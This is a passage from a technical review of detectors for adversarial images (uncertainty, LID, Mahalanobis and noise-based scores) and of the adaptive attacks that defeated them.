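An attacker can explicitly aim for low uncertainty. In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) were hopeful about Gaussian processes, a type of Bayesian model that can estimate its uncertainty without a neural network. In many of their tests, simple uncertainty thresholds rejected adversarial examples. In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) then searched for the smallest change to an input that made the model more than 95% confident of the wrong label and no more uncertain than it had been about the original.

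Grosse and colleagues found such examples for every input they tried, although the confidence often stopped just short of the target, at about 94.8%. The condition on uncertainty added little distortion. For 3s and 8s from MNIST, their measure of average distortion rose from 0.029 to 0.030. The examples also transferred to a Bayesian neural network, which misclassified many of them with high confidence and low uncertainty. The Bayesian network was usually uncertain when it misclassified C&W images made on an ordinary network, so testing a detector only on those images would have made it look effective. The experiments were small, with two classes at a time and 750 training examples, but they concluded that uncertainty measures can't serve as a defence.

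In a larger test, Feng and colleagues trained Bayesian networks by four methods, including dropout and HMC, and attacked them with FGSM, 40 steps of PGD, and a two-stage attack called PGD+. The first 40 steps of PGD+ make the classifier err, and the next 40 lower its uncertainty while keeping every pixel within the allowed distance of its original value. They found this more effective than pursuing both goals at once.

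Half of the test images were adversarial. The detector rejected the most uncertain images first, and Feng and colleagues averaged the classifier's accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection would score 50%, and a detector that rejected every natural image first would score 12.5%. The table gives the results for HMC and dropout, though HMC was not feasible for the CIFAR-10 network. Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

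| Dataset and method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| MNIST, dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |

Even ordinary PGD, which does not take uncertainty into account, made the dropout detectors much worse than random. It left adversarial images with lower uncertainty than natural ones, as Feinman and colleagues' longer attack had done in 2017. FGSM did not, which helps explain why studies that relied on it were optimistic. HMC stayed above 50% on MNIST even under PGD+, so its uncertainty retained some information there, although Feng and colleagues describe every method as failing. HMC lost that advantage on Fashion-MNIST.

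The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST and 8 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10. These limits are common in robustness research, but they allow more distortion than Carlini and Wagner needed. The experiment therefore shows that the detectors fail within these limits, but it doesn't measure how much extra distortion each detector forces an attacker to add.

A designer might respond by rejecting images with unusually low uncertainty. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) tested both this rule and the usual one, which rejects high uncertainty. With the usual rule, measures of total and aleatoric uncertainty were best at detecting FGSM images, and epistemic measures were best at detecting PGD images. The right measure, and even the right direction for the threshold, depends on the attack, which the defender can't choose. If the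 defender rejected both extremes, an attacker could still aim for a typical value, as Hendrycks and Gimpel had done with softmax probabilities.

Feng and colleagues also attacked images that plainly don't belong to the training data. They mixed digits with pictures of clothing that they had altered to lower the networks' uncertainty, and showed both to networks trained on MNIST. On the same scale as before, dropout scored 20% and HMC 47%. This undermines the idea behind the method, because an image can be far from every digit in the training set and still leave the network less uncertain than a real digit does.

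Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) later gave attackers finer control in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*. The attacker specifies the entire prediction that the model should return, then searches for a small change to the input that brings the model's average prediction close to it. If the target is 99% on the wrong label and 1% on the right one, a successful attack produces the wrong label with low entropy. Mutual information cannot exceed that entropy, so it is low too. The method needs only samples of the model's predictions and their gradients, so it applies to dropout, HMC and other approximations. Arce and colleagues report that it is particularly effective at manipulating uncertainty, but they study Bayesian prediction in general, not detectors of adversarial images.

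*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) tests Bayesian networks against attacks including PGD+ and one that maximises entropy. The networks it defends learn from attacked data or respond to attacks while in use, so the defence doesn't rely on an uncertainty threshold. If a detector does rely on one, an attack that raises entropy could make the system reject images that the classifier labels correctly. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the system would then not need to fool the classifier.

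## Do distances inside the network give adversarial images away?

A kernel density score is high when many training images lie close to a new image. Ma and colleagues instead used local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from the new image. In their tests, LID detected adversarial images better than density and dropout scores did.

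### Dimension as a rate of growth

Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 4, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 8. These factors are 2² and 2³, and the exponent is the dimension. In m dimensions, enlarging the radius from r₁ to r₂ multiplies the volume by (r₂/r₁)^m, so

m = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(r₂/r₁)

The same formula works with a count of data points in place of the volume. Suppose 10 natural images lie within distance 1 of some image and 40 lie within distance 2. Doubling the distance quadruples the count, so around that image the data spread out like points on a two-dimensional surface, however many pixels each image has. If 320 images lay within distance 2, the dimension would be 5.

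The exact definition uses F(r), the probability that a randomly drawn natural image lies within distance r of the image x:

LID(x) = limit of r · F′(r) / F(r) as r shrinks to 0

F′ is the derivative of F. If F(r) = c · r^m for some constant c, then F′(r) = c · m · r^(m−1), and the expression equals m at every r. Real data don't fill a surface this evenly, so LID is rarely a whole number.

Nobody knows F for real images, but a detector can estimate LID from the distances r₁, r₂, …, r_k between x and its k nearest neighbours, from nearest to furthest:

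LID(x) ≈ −1 / [ (1/k) · Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / r_k) ]

This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the dimension that makes the observed distances most probable. It works because the logarithm of r_k/rᵢ averages about 1/m when F is proportional to r^m.

If the four nearest neighbours of x are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the logarithms of the ratios are −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0, their average is −0.592, and the estimate is 1.69. If the distances are 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the average is −0.080 and the estimate is 12.5. In the second case, x has no neighbours closer than 3.4, and all four are at nearly the same distance. This happens in high-dimensional spaces because most of a ball's volume lies near its surface.

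### Why LID should rise off the manifold

Ma and colleagues reasoned that the LID of a natural image is the dimension of the surface it lies on, which is much lower than the number of pixels. An attack can change every pixel, so it can push the image off that surface in any direction. The altered image's neighbours then probably come from several surfaces, such as those of the old and new classes, and together these surfaces span more dimensions than any one of them does.

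Moving an image off even a single surface raises the estimate. For example, an image on a flat sheet with neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 has an estimate of 1.69. If the image moves 3 units straight off the sheet, the distances become 3.16, 3.61, 4.24 and 5, and the estimate rises to 4.2. At 10 units it is about 26, because all the neighbours are now almost equally far away.

Density can miss this difference because it depends on how far away the neighbours are, whereas LID depends only on the ratios between their distances. Shrinking the distances 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 by about a third gives them the same average as 1, 2, 3 and 4, but their LID estimate stays at 12.5. Ma and colleagues drew a two-dimensional example in which a natural and an adversarial point had the same number of neighbours within a fixed distance, the same mean distance to their nearest neighbours and the same kernel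 density. The LID estimate was 1.53 for the natural point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

In the sheet example, the estimate stays at 1.69 if the image moves only 0.1 units off the sheet. An adversarial change is usually much smaller than the distance between neighbouring photographs, so LID should hardly rise in pixel space. It is more likely to rise in the later layers, where the network has amplified the change enough to alter the label. Ma and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this, as their LID estimates began to separate C&W images from the rest only in the fully connected layers near the end of the network, and did so most clearly at the softmax output.

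### One estimate for every layer

To train their detector, Ma and colleagues took minibatches of 100 natural images. They made an adversarial version of each image and a noisy version with a random change of the same size. They passed all three versions through the classifier and estimated LID at every layer, counting operations such as pooling and ReLU as separate layers. For the CIFAR-10 network, this gave 26 LID estimates per image.

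The detector compares a new image's activations with those of a minibatch of natural training images. The neighbours always came from the natural minibatch, with k (the number of neighbours) set to 20 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 30 on SVHN. A hundred images are a very small sample for estimating a dimension, but searching them is fast, and the estimates only have to differ between natural and adversarial images. A logistic regression learned one weight per layer, with natural and noisy images both treated as harmless.

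These were the AUCs when the detector trained and tested on the same attack:

| Dataset | Fast gradient | Iterative, stopped at boundary | Iterative, far past boundary | JSMA | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 92.2% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 82.5% | 99.8% | 95.9% | 98.9% |
| SVHN | 97.6% | 87.6% | 99.7% | 95.1% | 97.6% |

The combined density and dropout detector had a lower AUC than LID in every comparison, with 95.4% on MNIST, 93.8% on CIFAR-10 and 90.7% on SVHN for C&W images. LID also detected attacks it had not been trained on. A CIFAR-10 LID detector trained only on fast-gradient images had an AUC of 93.3% on C&W images and 91.6% on iterative images far past the boundary. The dropout score, trained the same way, had an AUC of 2.7% on those iterative images. Ma and colleagues took LID's results on new attacks as a sign that different attacks lead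 to regions with similar dimensional properties.

### An adaptive attack that almost never worked

Ma and colleagues then attacked their own detector. They added a penalty for high LID to the C&W objective, as Carlini and Wagner had done for density, and searched over nine orders of magnitude for the penalty's best weight. The penalty used LID at only one layer, just before the softmax.

The attack failed on 100% of MNIST images, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of SVHN images against a simplified detector that also used only that layer. It failed every time on all three datasets against the full detector. Ma and colleagues concluded that adding LID to the attacker's objective, unlike adding density, did not make detection harder.

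Their stated aim was to describe the regions where adversarial examples lie, not to present LID as a finished defence, and they left attacks with different confidence levels to future work. But designers of defences hope to see an attack with full access fail almost every time, and readers could easily take that result as a claim of robustness.

### High-confidence examples

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined the detector without adapting their attack to it. They obtained a version trained on C&W images from Ma and colleagues, and trained another on FGSM images themselves. They attacked only the classifier, searching for high-confidence adversarial examples with a small L-infinity distortion.

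The attack cut the classifier's accuracy to 2% without changing any pixel value by more than 0.015, about four steps out of 255. The detector rejected 3% of these adversarial images and 2% of unaltered test images. The summary table in the same paper instead lists 5% accuracy within a distortion of 0.031, but by either figure the detector offered almost no protection.

Ma and colleagues found the clearest signal in the softmax layer, which may explain why confidence matters so much. The classifier assigns high confidence to most natural images, so their softmax outputs cluster near a few points, one for each class. A C&W image with κ = 0 has only just crossed the decision boundary, and its two highest probabilities are nearly equal. Its output is therefore between two clusters, at a similar distance from many neighbours, and its LID is high. If the attacker raises κ, the output moves into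 the wrong class's cluster and its neighbourhood resembles that of a natural image.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Ma and colleagues' detector also caught nearly all the iterative images that were far past the boundary. Those images had a mean L2 distortion of 3.39 on CIFAR-10, while a limit of 0.015 per colour value allows at most 0.83. The larger changes may have affected other layers' outputs in ways that the logistic regression could learn.

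### Why the failed attack was weak evidence

Athalye and colleagues also explained why the earlier attack had failed. The gradient of the LID penalty describes how to change the distances to the current k nearest neighbours. As the image moves, other images become its nearest neighbours, and the best direction towards a low-LID neighbourhood may be quite different. Gradient descent therefore got stuck, producing images that either did not fool the classifier or still had high LID.

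The failure rate alone should have raised suspicion, because the C&W attack has no upper limit on distortion and should eventually succeed on almost every image. A 100% failure rate mainly shows that the search is poor.

Even when an attack is less obviously faulty, its failure is little evidence that a detector is robust, because weak detectors often survive poor attacks. Suppose that 10 of 100 proposed detectors are robust, that robust detectors always survive their designers' adaptive attack, and that weak ones survive it half the time. Then 10 robust and 45 weak detectors would survive, so a survivor would have only an 18% chance of being robust. A better attack would raise that chance by defeating more of the weak detectors.

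The attacker who knew about LID did worse than one who ignored it, which is another sign that the search had failed. Athalye and colleagues concluded that LID is not an adequate defence, and questioned whether a high LID value is a basic property of adversarial examples rather than a by-product of certain attacks.

### Training on the right confidence

The detector might have failed only because its training set contained no high-confidence examples. To test this, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018, *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*) trained a separate LID detector for each confidence level and attacked it with images made in the same way as its training images. This favours the defender, who would not normally know the attacker's settings. The table gives their results for the C&W attack.

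| Confidence κ | MNIST, AUC | MNIST, detected | CIFAR-10, AUC | CIFAR-10, detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2% | 58.6% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| 10 | 86.0% | 53.8% | 93.9% | 65.4% |
| 20 | 78.6% | 36.8% | 83.2% | 43.2% |
| 30 | 77.8% | 31.5% | 82.9% | 43.3% |
| 40 | 81.9% | 48.9% | 82.9% | 40.4% |

The CIFAR-10 result at κ = 0 is close to Ma and colleagues', but the MNIST result is ten points lower. Their C&W images on MNIST had a mean distortion of 4.21, about twice what Carlini and Wagner needed on an undefended network, which may have made the images easier to detect. Against high-confidence attacks, the detector still did better than chance on both datasets, with an AUC well above 50%, but it missed more than half of them.

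The choice of attack affected detection even at κ = 0. EAD, a variant of the C&W attack, also penalises the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, which favours changing fewer of them. Although it was trained on EAD, the CIFAR-10 detector caught only 43% or 65% of EAD images, depending on the rule for selecting the final image.

A defender who doesn't know the confidence level could train the detector on several levels at once. When Lu and colleagues combined five levels, the detection rate was below 45% for every attack. For C&W images at κ = 0 on CIFAR-10, it fell from 89% to 45%, even though the training set still included such images. This is probably because raising the confidence changes how LID varies across the layers. A logistic regression has only one weight per layer, so weights that suit low-confidence images may be wrong for high-confidence ones.

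Lu and colleagues also made adversarial examples on other networks and transferred them. On MNIST, with EAD at κ = 40, the detector caught 31% of the images, the classifier correctly labelled under 1% that the detector missed, and about 68% fooled both. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught between 1% and 23% of transferred images, partly because some attacks were weak. At κ = 0, it caught 1% of the C&W images, but the classifier labelled 96% of the C&W images correctly. Even with EAD at κ = 40, only about 19% of the transferred images fooled both.

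A later comparison, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), found that LID detected most attacks with full access to the classifier much better than the combined density and dropout scores did. Its main weakness there was a high false positive rate on every dataset except MNIST when it had been trained on attacks such as PGD or C&W. It was also poor at detecting very small changes to an image.

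### Distance to the centre of a class

LID needs a set of stored natural images for comparison. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced them with a short summary: the average feature vector μ_c of each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary around their class averages and which of them vary together. The anomaly score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

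D(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

f(x) stands for the features of x, and T turns a column of numbers into a row so that the product is a single number. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ measures each difference relative to the usual spread in that direction. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. An image that differs from its class average by 2 in the first feature has D = (2/2)² = 1. An image that differs by only 0.5 in the second has D = (0.5/0.1)² = 25, so it is much more unusual even though it is closer to the average in ordinary distance.

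The score treats each class as a Gaussian cloud with its own centre, while all the clouds have the same shape. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) gives a practical reason for sharing the shape, which is that most classes have too few examples to estimate a covariance matrix reliably. Lee and colleagues also had a theoretical reason. When one compares the log-densities of two such clouds at the same point, the quadratic term f(x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f(x) cancels. For equally common classes, what remains for class c is

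μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ f(x) − ½ μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c

This is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, like a logit in the last layer of a network. Gaussian classes of the same shape therefore lead to a softmax classifier. Lee and colleagues inferred that the features of a trained softmax classifier might be Gaussian. But other distributions can also produce a softmax classifier, so the features need not be Gaussian.

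Their better evidence was that labelling CIFAR-10 images by the nearest class average was 94.1% accurate on a 34-layer ResNet, compared with 93.6% for the softmax. This shows that the averages describe the classes well enough to tell them apart, but not that the density is accurate far from the averages, where a detector relies on it. One reviewer for NIPS 2018, which accepted the paper and published its reviews, wanted more analysis of the Gaussian assumption and doubted that it held outside the deepest layers.

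### One score for two tasks

Lee and colleagues wanted a detector that would also reject ordinary out-of-distribution images, such as a house number shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier. They added two steps to the basic score. Before scoring an image, the detector takes one small gradient sign step that moves the image closer to its nearest class average, because this widened the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. It also computes scores at several layers and combines them with logistic regression, as Ma and colleagues had done with LID.

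With a threshold that rejected 5% of CIFAR-10 images, the basic score rejected 54.5% of SVHN images. Adding the gradient step raised this to 92.3%, and using both additions raised it to 96.4%. Rejecting images with a low top softmax probability rejected 32.5%. However, Lee and colleagues had tuned the detector on 1,000 SVHN images. When they tuned it on FGSM images instead, it rejected 75.8% of SVHN images.

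To detect adversarial images, they trained the detector on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images and their altered versions. The table compares the detector's AUCs with those of LID on the same ResNet.

| Attack | LID, trained on this attack | Mahalanobis, trained on this attack | LID, trained on FGSM | Mahalanobis, trained on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Iterative | 96.3% | 99.6% | 95.4% | 98.9% |
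| DeepFool | 88.5% | 91.6% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| C&W | 82.2% | 95.8% | 77.5% | 93.9% |

The Mahalanobis score did better in every comparison here and in nearly all those on other networks and datasets. The introduction to Lee and colleagues' paper gives almost the same C&W figures, 82.9% and 95.8%, but describes them as detection rates at a 5% false positive rate. This is probably a mistake, since the results list them as AUCs, and a detector with an AUC of 95.8% can have a much lower detection rate.

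LID's AUC of 82.2% on C&W images is also far below the 98.9% that Ma and colleagues reported on the same dataset. The two groups used different networks and attack settings, and Ma and colleagues trained their detector on 80% of the test images that the classifier labelled correctly. Such a detector's AUC evidently depends heavily on experimental details.

The reviewer who questioned the Gaussian assumption also objected to training a detector on the same attack it will face, because this reduces the problem to telling two known classes apart. The results after training only on FGSM partly address this objection, but they still come from attackers who didn't know about the detector. Another NIPS reviewer thought several layers of constraints would probably make the system harder to fool than earlier ones, but called the adversarial results "unlikely to stay true for a long time".

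### Garbage images

Lee and colleagues tested an attacker with full access to the detector. The attack adjusted an image until its features were as close as possible to the average of a chosen class, either in one late layer or at the end of every block of the ResNet. The images looked like random noise. The classifier assigned them to the chosen class, but the detector distinguished them from CIFAR-10 test images better than the other methods did. Lee and colleagues concluded that the detector was robust.

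These "garbage images" are a different problem from adversarial examples, because the objective had no term that kept them close to a natural image. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a small change to a photograph can fool both the classifier and the detector. The objective also left out the gradient step that the detector takes before scoring, although the attacker could have included it. Lee and colleagues found this step very useful for catching the garbage images. It can usually move a natural image closer to its class average, but it may overshoot if the attack has already placed the image as close as possible.

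Lee and colleagues pointed out that an attacker needs information about the training data to know the class averages and covariance matrix. This is probably a small obstacle, because the attacker could estimate both from other images of the same classes, and Carlini and Wagner had needed only 5% of the training set to defeat the density score.

### Later adaptive tests

*Learning To Characterize Adversarial Subspaces* (2019) describes an attack that avoids LID's difficulty with changing neighbours. It picks the nearest natural image with a different label and moves the adversarial image towards it in feature space. If the features of the two images matched exactly at some layer, every later layer would produce the same output for both. The adversarial image would get the wrong label, and any score computed from those layers would be the same for both images. In practice the match is only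 approximate, but the attack fooled the LID detector up to 72% of the time and the Mahalanobis detector up to 80%.

The same attack fooled the paper's own detector only 16% of the time. That detector takes a set of discrete points, which makes gradients hard to compute, so the attack had to approximate them. As with Ma and colleagues' test of LID, the low success rate may reflect the difficulty of the search more than the strength of the detector.

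Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) refined the score further in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*. They criticised the assumption that all classes have the same covariance, let it differ between classes, and estimated it with methods that ignore outliers, for example by choosing the subset of training images whose features are most tightly packed. Ignoring outliers protects the estimate from bad training data, but an attacker who alters a new image doesn't need to corrupt the estimate, only to find an image that scores as typical.

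*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) shows how far such an image can be from natural data. Its attack makes a large, visible change to an image while keeping the classifier's correct label. At an L2 distortion of 16 on CIFAR-10, the attacked network still labelled every image correctly with almost complete confidence, but a separately trained network classified fewer than half correctly. Detectors that relied on the network's confidence caught none of the altered images. A Mahalanobis detector that rejected 5% of natural images caught them all, but once the attack was adapted to the detector, it evaded detection without becoming any less successful. Many of these images had become coloured noise, yet the attack could still give them features at an ordinary distance from a class average.

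## How have detectors proposed since 2019 fared against adaptive attacks?

Almost no designers had run adaptive attacks on their own defences when Carlini and Wagner published their study in 2017, but nearly all had by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry chose thirteen recent defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and got past every one, usually with a simpler attack than the designers had used. The designers of twelve confirmed the results. Several of the thirteen were detectors, and their designers' own attacks had often failed because those attacks optimised the wrong objective.

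### Noise as a probe

In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) proposed a detector that adds random noise to an image and measures how the classifier's logits change. They argued that an adversarial change depends on fine details of the image that noise disturbs, so adding noise partly undoes the attack and shifts the logits back towards the true class. In a natural image, the logits should shift less and in no particular direction.

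Suppose the classifier gives an image x the label y. For every other class z, the detector measures how much of y's lead over z disappears under noise:

g(x, z) = [Z(x)_y − Z(x)_z] − E[Z(x + η)_y − Z(x + η)_z]

Z stands for the logits, η is the noise, and E is the average over many draws. The detector standardizes g using its mean and standard deviation for natural images labelled y. It rejects the image if the result exceeds a threshold for any class z.

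Suppose an image is labelled "cat" and noise cuts that label's lead over "dog" from 8 to 7, so g is 1. If g averages 0.8 for natural cats, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standardised score is 0.4, which is ordinary. If an attacker has turned a dog into a "cat" and noise cuts the lead from 8 to 3, g is 5 and the standardised score is 8.4. This high score also suggests that the image really shows a dog. With a refined version of this idea, Roth and colleagues labelled 92.7% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 96.0% of natural ones.

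To explain why noise should lead back to the true class, they measured distances between images. With changes of up to 8 steps out of 255 per colour value, an adversarial image was only about 7.5% as far from its original as from the nearest other image in the dataset. They also found that adversarial images were farther from the nearest decision boundary than natural ones, with mean distances of 0.37 and 0.27, so the detector was not merely picking out images near a boundary.

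Against PGD, the detector caught 99.1% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10 and rejected 0.2% of natural ones. For one large network on ImageNet, it caught 99.8% and rejected 0.8%. Roth and colleagues then attacked the detector with the method that had defeated the dropout detector in 2017. They averaged the classifier's loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, so that the classifier would still give the wrong label when noise was added. The detector still caught 71.4% of the adversarial images and rejected 4.5% of natural ones, and they concluded that even an attacker who knew of it could not evade it.

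### Why the informed attack failed

The score g is the difference between two leads, one without noise and one with it. Tramèr and colleagues considered the two separately and found that the usual attacks get at least one of them wrong. The following numbers are invented, but they show the pattern:

- A natural image has a lead of 8 without noise and 7 with it, so g is 1.
- A C&W image with κ = 0 has only just crossed the boundary. Its lead is 0.5 without noise, and with noise the true class overtakes the wrong one by 4, so g is 4.5.
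- PGD makes the classifier as confident as possible. The lead is 30 without noise and 20 with it, so g is 10.
- PGD averaged over noisy copies gives leads of 40 and 34. The label never changes under noise, but g is still 6.

Roth and colleagues had tried the last attack. It worked against dropout because high confidence in the wrong label removes the disagreement that the dropout detector relied on, but it works badly against a detector that also penalises excessive confidence.

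An attacker therefore needs an image with ordinary confidence and ordinary stability. Tramèr and colleagues chose a natural image x_t from the target class and minimised the squared distance between its logits and those of the adversarial image:

‖Z(x′) − Z(x_t)‖²

An attack with a new objective fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the images. A more elaborate version of the detector, which used ten kinds of noise and had to run the network thousands of times per image, caught 10%. Averaging the objective over noise as well lowered both detection rates to 0%, below the false positive rate. The changes to the images were no larger than those in the original tests.

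Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently found almost the same attack, which they called logit mimicry. They calculated the average logits of natural images in each class, with and without noise, and made the adversarial image imitate both averages instead of copying one natural image.

They also tried to strengthen the defence by training a small neural network to tell natural from adversarial images, using the ten logits of the original image and the ten average logits of its noisy copies. They later retrained it on mimicry images, then ran 25 rounds of attacking the detector and training it on the results. The table shows the share of adversarial CIFAR-10 images that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 5%. The adaptive attack combines logit mimicry with the trained detector's loss.

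| Detector | C&W loss | C&W loss with noise | Logit mimicry | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original noise test | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% | – |
| Network trained on C&W loss | 100% | 93.5% | 1.6% | – |
| Network trained on mimicry | – | – | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| Network after 25 rounds | – | – | 83.1% | 2.9% |

Training on mimicry images helped only against the attack that produced them. Under the adaptive attack, both retrained networks rejected adversarial images less often than natural ones. One likely reason is that each network receives only 20 numbers, which the attacker can control by adjusting 3,072 colour values.

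Hosseini and colleagues concluded that no detector could rely on logits. Their experiments support this for an ordinary classifier, but they did not test an adversarially trained one. Earlier work had found that the logits of adversarially trained classifiers are hard to match, and Tramèr and colleagues left open how well the noise test would work with such a classifier.

### Matching the features of a natural image

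The same attack works at any layer, and a version of it had often fooled the LID and Mahalanobis detectors. The attacker picks a natural image x_t from another class and looks for a small change to x that minimises

‖φ(x′) − φ(x_t)‖²

Here φ(x) stands for the features of x at the chosen layer. If φ(x′) = φ(x_t), the classifier gives x′ the same label as x_t, and a detector that uses only this layer and later ones can reject x′ only if it also rejects x_t. The attacker can choose an x_t that the detector accepts.

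Feature matching is a good early test for any detector that relies on the classifier's features, including those that use density, LID or Mahalanobis scores. The attacker needs neither the detector's formula nor its gradient. One objective covers both the classifier and the detector, so the attacker doesn't have to balance separate loss terms, a problem that spoiled many earlier attacks.

Another of the thirteen defences, by Li and colleagues, used a classifier that modelled how the images of each class arise, and rejected an image whose class probabilities were unusual for its label. It used three networks, four scoring terms and a lot of random sampling. Tramèr and colleagues first tried to lower the detector's score directly, which was slow and unsuccessful. But on CIFAR-10 the whole system took its input from one layer of a separately trained network. They altered images so that their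 features at that layer matched those of a natural image. This attack succeeded every time, and they didn't have to attack the rest of the system.

An attack that matches features at one layer is not guaranteed to fool a detector that examines earlier layers, the pixels, or a different network. It may also fail against a detector that alters the image first, since two images with the same features may respond differently to noise. The attack on the noise test therefore had to match logits under noise as well.

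### Two conditions that seemed to exclude each other

In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) proposed checking for two properties of natural images, expecting that an attacker would struggle to reproduce both: random noise rarely changes an image's label, but a gradient-based attack can change it in a few steps. An adversarial image just across the decision boundary lacks the first property, because noise easily pushes it back. If the attacker moves it deeper into the wrong class to make it stable, it lacks the second, because it is now too far from any boundary.

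This approach treats an image as suspect if it is hard to attack, whereas the uncertainty scores of 2017 treated closeness to a decision boundary as a sign of attack.

The detector first adds Gaussian noise to the image and sums the absolute changes in the class probabilities. It then runs its own attacks on the image, counting the gradient steps needed to reach a randomly chosen class and the steps needed to reach any class other than the predicted one. It rejects the image if any of the three numbers is too high.

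In tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, making adversarial images as stable under noise as natural ones seemed to make them stand out on a second measure, the number of steps needed to change their label again. The attack needed about 100 steps before its images' stability began to overlap with that of natural images, and the second measure began to rise at about the same point. After 400 steps, the middle 40% of adversarial images had almost no overlap with the middle 40% of natural ones on the second measure.

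Yu and colleagues then wrote an attack on the complete detector. The attack's loss had four terms: one for the wrong label, one for stability under noise, and two that encouraged the label to change after one more gradient step. On ImageNet, the detector caught at least 49% of the resulting images at a false positive rate of 20%, and at least 26.4% at a rate of 10%. An earlier detector that they attacked in a similar way caught almost none.

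The attack's step size affected which test caught more of its images. In one series of attacks on ImageNet, the noise test caught 58.5% of images when the steps were small, and the test with a random target class caught 20.5%. With larger steps, the noise test caught 6.6% and the random-target test caught 72.4%. Yu and colleagues took this as a sign that the conditions for passing the two tests conflict for an attacker.

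They did not claim the detector was unbeatable. They acknowledged that it had a high false positive rate and took about five seconds to check a natural image. They also advised against using it on datasets whose natural images lack the two properties, such as CIFAR-10, where their classifier tolerated much less noise.

But natural images meet both conditions, so the two can't exclude each other in general. If the boundary is flat, an image can also lie close to it and still rarely cross it under random noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 for each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 colour values. Its total length is about 0.55, but it is spread over all directions, so its component towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.01. An image 0.03 beyond the boundary would fall back across it in about one draw in a thousand, although an attack aimed straight at the boundary would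 have to move it only 0.03. Real boundaries curve, so this doesn't prove that an adversarial image that meets both conditions always exists, but it makes one plausible.

### Searching between two images

Tramèr and colleagues doubted that anyone could minimise the four loss terms together. They expected the first term to dominate and the others to have little effect. In the published results, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with one standard loss and over 32% with another at the same distortion limit. They also found this gap odd, because success rates with the two losses usually differ by a few percentage points.

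The cause was that the code's version of PGD used the gradient itself to set each step. PGD with an L-infinity limit normally uses only the sign of each gradient value, so every step has the same size. The gradient can be 0.00001 or smaller when the classifier is confident and as large as 1 when two classes are nearly tied. The detector used the same code to count its steps, so its count depended on the classifier's confidence as well as the distance to the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues thought the standard version would probably have made the detector stronger.

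They could have tried feature matching again but chose a more direct method. They first used PGD to make a high-confidence adversarial image x′, which was stable under noise but too far from the boundary. They then looked along the straight line between it and the natural image x:

x_α = α · x′ + (1 − α) · x

Setting α = 0 gives the natural image, and α = 1 gives the adversarial one. The label changes somewhere in between. Just past that point, the misclassified image is often already stable under noise but still near the decision boundary. They tested 1,000 values of α, but this was slow and sometimes failed because the right value was below 0.0001.

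A binary search between the natural image and the adversarial one was faster. If the midpoint is stable but too hard to attack, the search moves towards the natural image. If it is easy to attack but unstable, the search moves towards the adversarial one. If it is both unstable and too hard to attack, the attacker starts again with a new x′. In the published description, the search limits move the other way, which appears to be a mistake.

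This attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector rejected none of the images. The conflict that Yu and colleagues had measured therefore came from the path their attack took through the image space. Gradient descent moved past the region where images fool both the classifier and the detector, but a search along a line found it.

### A detector that partly held

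The thirteen also included Yin and colleagues' method, which trains one detector per class against an attack. Tramèr and colleagues thought its designers had done everything right and initially expected it to survive, because it was simple, showed no sign of hidden gradients, and its evaluation included a sensible adaptive attack.

Once that attack had fooled the classifier, it raised the highest score among all the detectors except the one for the true class. This was a flaw, because the system uses only the detector for the predicted class. If the classifier labels a 3 as a 7, raising the score of the detector for 9s achieves nothing and uses up distortion that the attacker needs elsewhere.

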